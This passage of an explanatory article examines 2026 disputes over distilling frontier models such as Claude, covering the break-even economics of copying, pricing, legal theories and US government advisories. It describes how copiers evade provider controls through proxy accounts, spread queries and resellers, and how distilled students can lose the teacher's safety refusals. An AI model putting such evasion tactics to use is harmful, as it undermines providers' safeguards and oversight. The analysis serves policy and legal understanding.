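| Service halves its price | $5,000 | 0.5 cents | 20 months |
| Service doubles its price | $8,000 | 3.5 cents | 4.6 months |

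The second and third rows assume that each mistake costs the company $1, so one percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 cent per answer. A student two points less accurate would never pay for itself, however many answers the company needed. With these numbers, a small difference in accuracy matters as much as a large change in price.

The calculation also assumes that the student stays good enough. If the service improves so much after six months that the company has to train a new student, the first one will have supplied only 300,000 answers, and the company will have lost money.

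### More domains and different prices

Xu and colleagues advised providers to cover more domains and reconsider their prices. Better coverage leaves a specialist less room to beat the service, but the provider needs good data for each new domain and cannot anticipate categories that a customer has invented for its own files.

According to Anthropic, the 2026 campaigns instead targeted Claude's most distinctive strengths: agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. A competitor that starts from behind gains by matching the teacher, even if it never surpasses it. A service that performs well in more domains is harder to beat, but it also gives such a competitor more to copy.

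Price changes also affect the two kinds of copier differently. Let *p* be the service's price per answer, *h* the student's hosting cost, *Q* the number of answers bought for training and *T* the other one-off costs. A customer replacing the service breaks even after

*N* = (*Qp* + *T*) / (*p* − *h*)

answers, provided that *p* is greater than *h*. Raising the price always lowers *N*. The increase applies once to each of the *Q* training answers, but the customer avoids it on every answer the student supplies, and *N* is always larger than *Q*. A higher price for everyone therefore gives this customer a stronger reason to copy.

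A lower price keeps customers but makes training data cheaper for a competitor building its own model to sell. It is hard to deter that competitor by raising the price when the alternative is paying people to do the same work. In 2022, Xu and colleagues' translation queries cost less than a hundredth as much as the human translations they replaced, so copying would still have been cheaper at ten times the price. A provider could raise the price only for high-volume use, but its largest honest customers would also pay more, and copiers could spread their queries over more accounts.

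### Contract, copyright and trade secrets

Anthropic bases its complaint on its terms of service and its restrictions on where customers may use Claude. A breach of terms is ordinarily a matter of contract, although Fortune (2026) described the alleged conduct as a violation of "corporate law". Providers can ban an account that breaks the terms, and they can sue its owner if they can identify the owner and a court has jurisdiction. Someone who only downloads a public collection of Claude's answers has not agreed to those terms.

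To win substantial damages, a provider would normally have to show what the breach cost it. That raises the question of how much the copied answers improved the student, which the public reports leave open.

Copyright gives providers less protection. US law requires a human author, and in 2025 a federal appeals court, in Thaler v. Perlmutter, upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine. An answer that a model writes by itself therefore probably has no copyright in the United States, though a person who edits or arranges such answers may own rights in the edits or arrangement. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights it has in an answer to the customer, but forbid using answers to develop competing models.

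Trade secret law is better suited to the weights, the training data and the hidden reasoning, because it protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, misrepresentation is an improper means of obtaining a secret, and using a fake account could count as misrepresentation. The Act treats reverse engineering as lawful, but a company that had agreed not to train a model on the answers, or had lied to get them, would find it hard to rely on that exception.

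Answers are harder to protect as secrets because the provider gives them to any customer who pays. A court might still look at the collection as a whole. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), a company had copied millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A provider could argue that millions of answers reveal a model in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because a student learns to behave somewhat like its teacher but does not recover the teacher's weights.

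### What the US government did in 2026

In April, the White House accused China of systematically extracting capabilities from American models. Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" in a memo quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. By May, according to Fudan University (2026), both chambers of Congress were working on legislation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were coordinating their response through an industry body. Fudan calls distillation a widely accepted technique and describes how a technical dispute became a matter of policy.

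The September advisory was the most detailed of these steps. The NSA and its partners recommended that companies look for suspicious accounts, share their findings with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. They described the copying as a violation of the companies' terms of use. An advisory creates no new offence or penalty, so the companies must still rely on existing law and their own controls.

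Help Net Security, in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), adds that the agencies suggest switching suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. Warning signs include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. A legitimate company that runs automated work could show the same signs, and would then pay for worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that do not harm ordinary customers, but reports that resellers mix copiers' queries with unrelated ones. A provider that alters a reseller's answers may therefore harm people who have copied nothing.

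In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) judged existing defences insufficient. Publishing a model openly also limits any later remedy for copying. BGR observed in 2025 that anyone could already download DeepSeek's R1, so proof of copying would not have removed it from circulation.

### The case for learning from outputs

Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. The dispute is over whose consent it requires. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta releases open-weight models, defended learning from other models as a principle of open-source development and warned that restrictions would disadvantage the United States. On this view, a customer who has paid for an answer may learn from it, as a reader may learn from a book. BGR also cites a Financial Times report that AI companies in China and the United States commonly train on the output of larger firms'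 models.

The accusers have also trained on other people's work without asking. BGR called OpenAI's complaint ironic, since the company may have trained ChatGPT on copyrighted material without consent. In 2025, a US judge held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. If training on copyrighted books can be fair use, it is hard to see why training on a model's answers, which copyright does not protect, should be infringement.

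That argument is strong against a copyright claim but weaker against a contract claim, because fair use does not entitle anyone to open false accounts or break a promise. Many authors never had a chance to set terms for training on their books, whereas the AI companies wrote terms that their customers accepted. A defender of the copiers can answer that this distinction rewards whoever gathered public text first and then used a contract to restrict the use of what they made from it.

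The safety objection does not depend on who owns the answers. If a student model can help with a cyberattack that its teacher would refuse to assist, it is equally dangerous whether its developer bought the teacher's answers or stole them. A model trained on the developer's own data and released without safeguards would be just as dangerous, so the objection is a reason to require safeguards on every capable model, copied or not.
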